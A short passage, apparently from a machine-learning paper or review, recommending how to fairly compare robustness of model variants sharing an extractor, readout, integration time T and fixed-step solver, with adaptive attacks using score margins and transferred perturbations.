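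A fair comparison would use the same extractor, readout, T and fixed-step solver for every version, and include one version with only an ordinary weight penalty. The attacks would need to use the gap between scores as well as the cross-entropy loss, and include perturbations computed on copies with a shorter T and on the extractor with a plain classifier.
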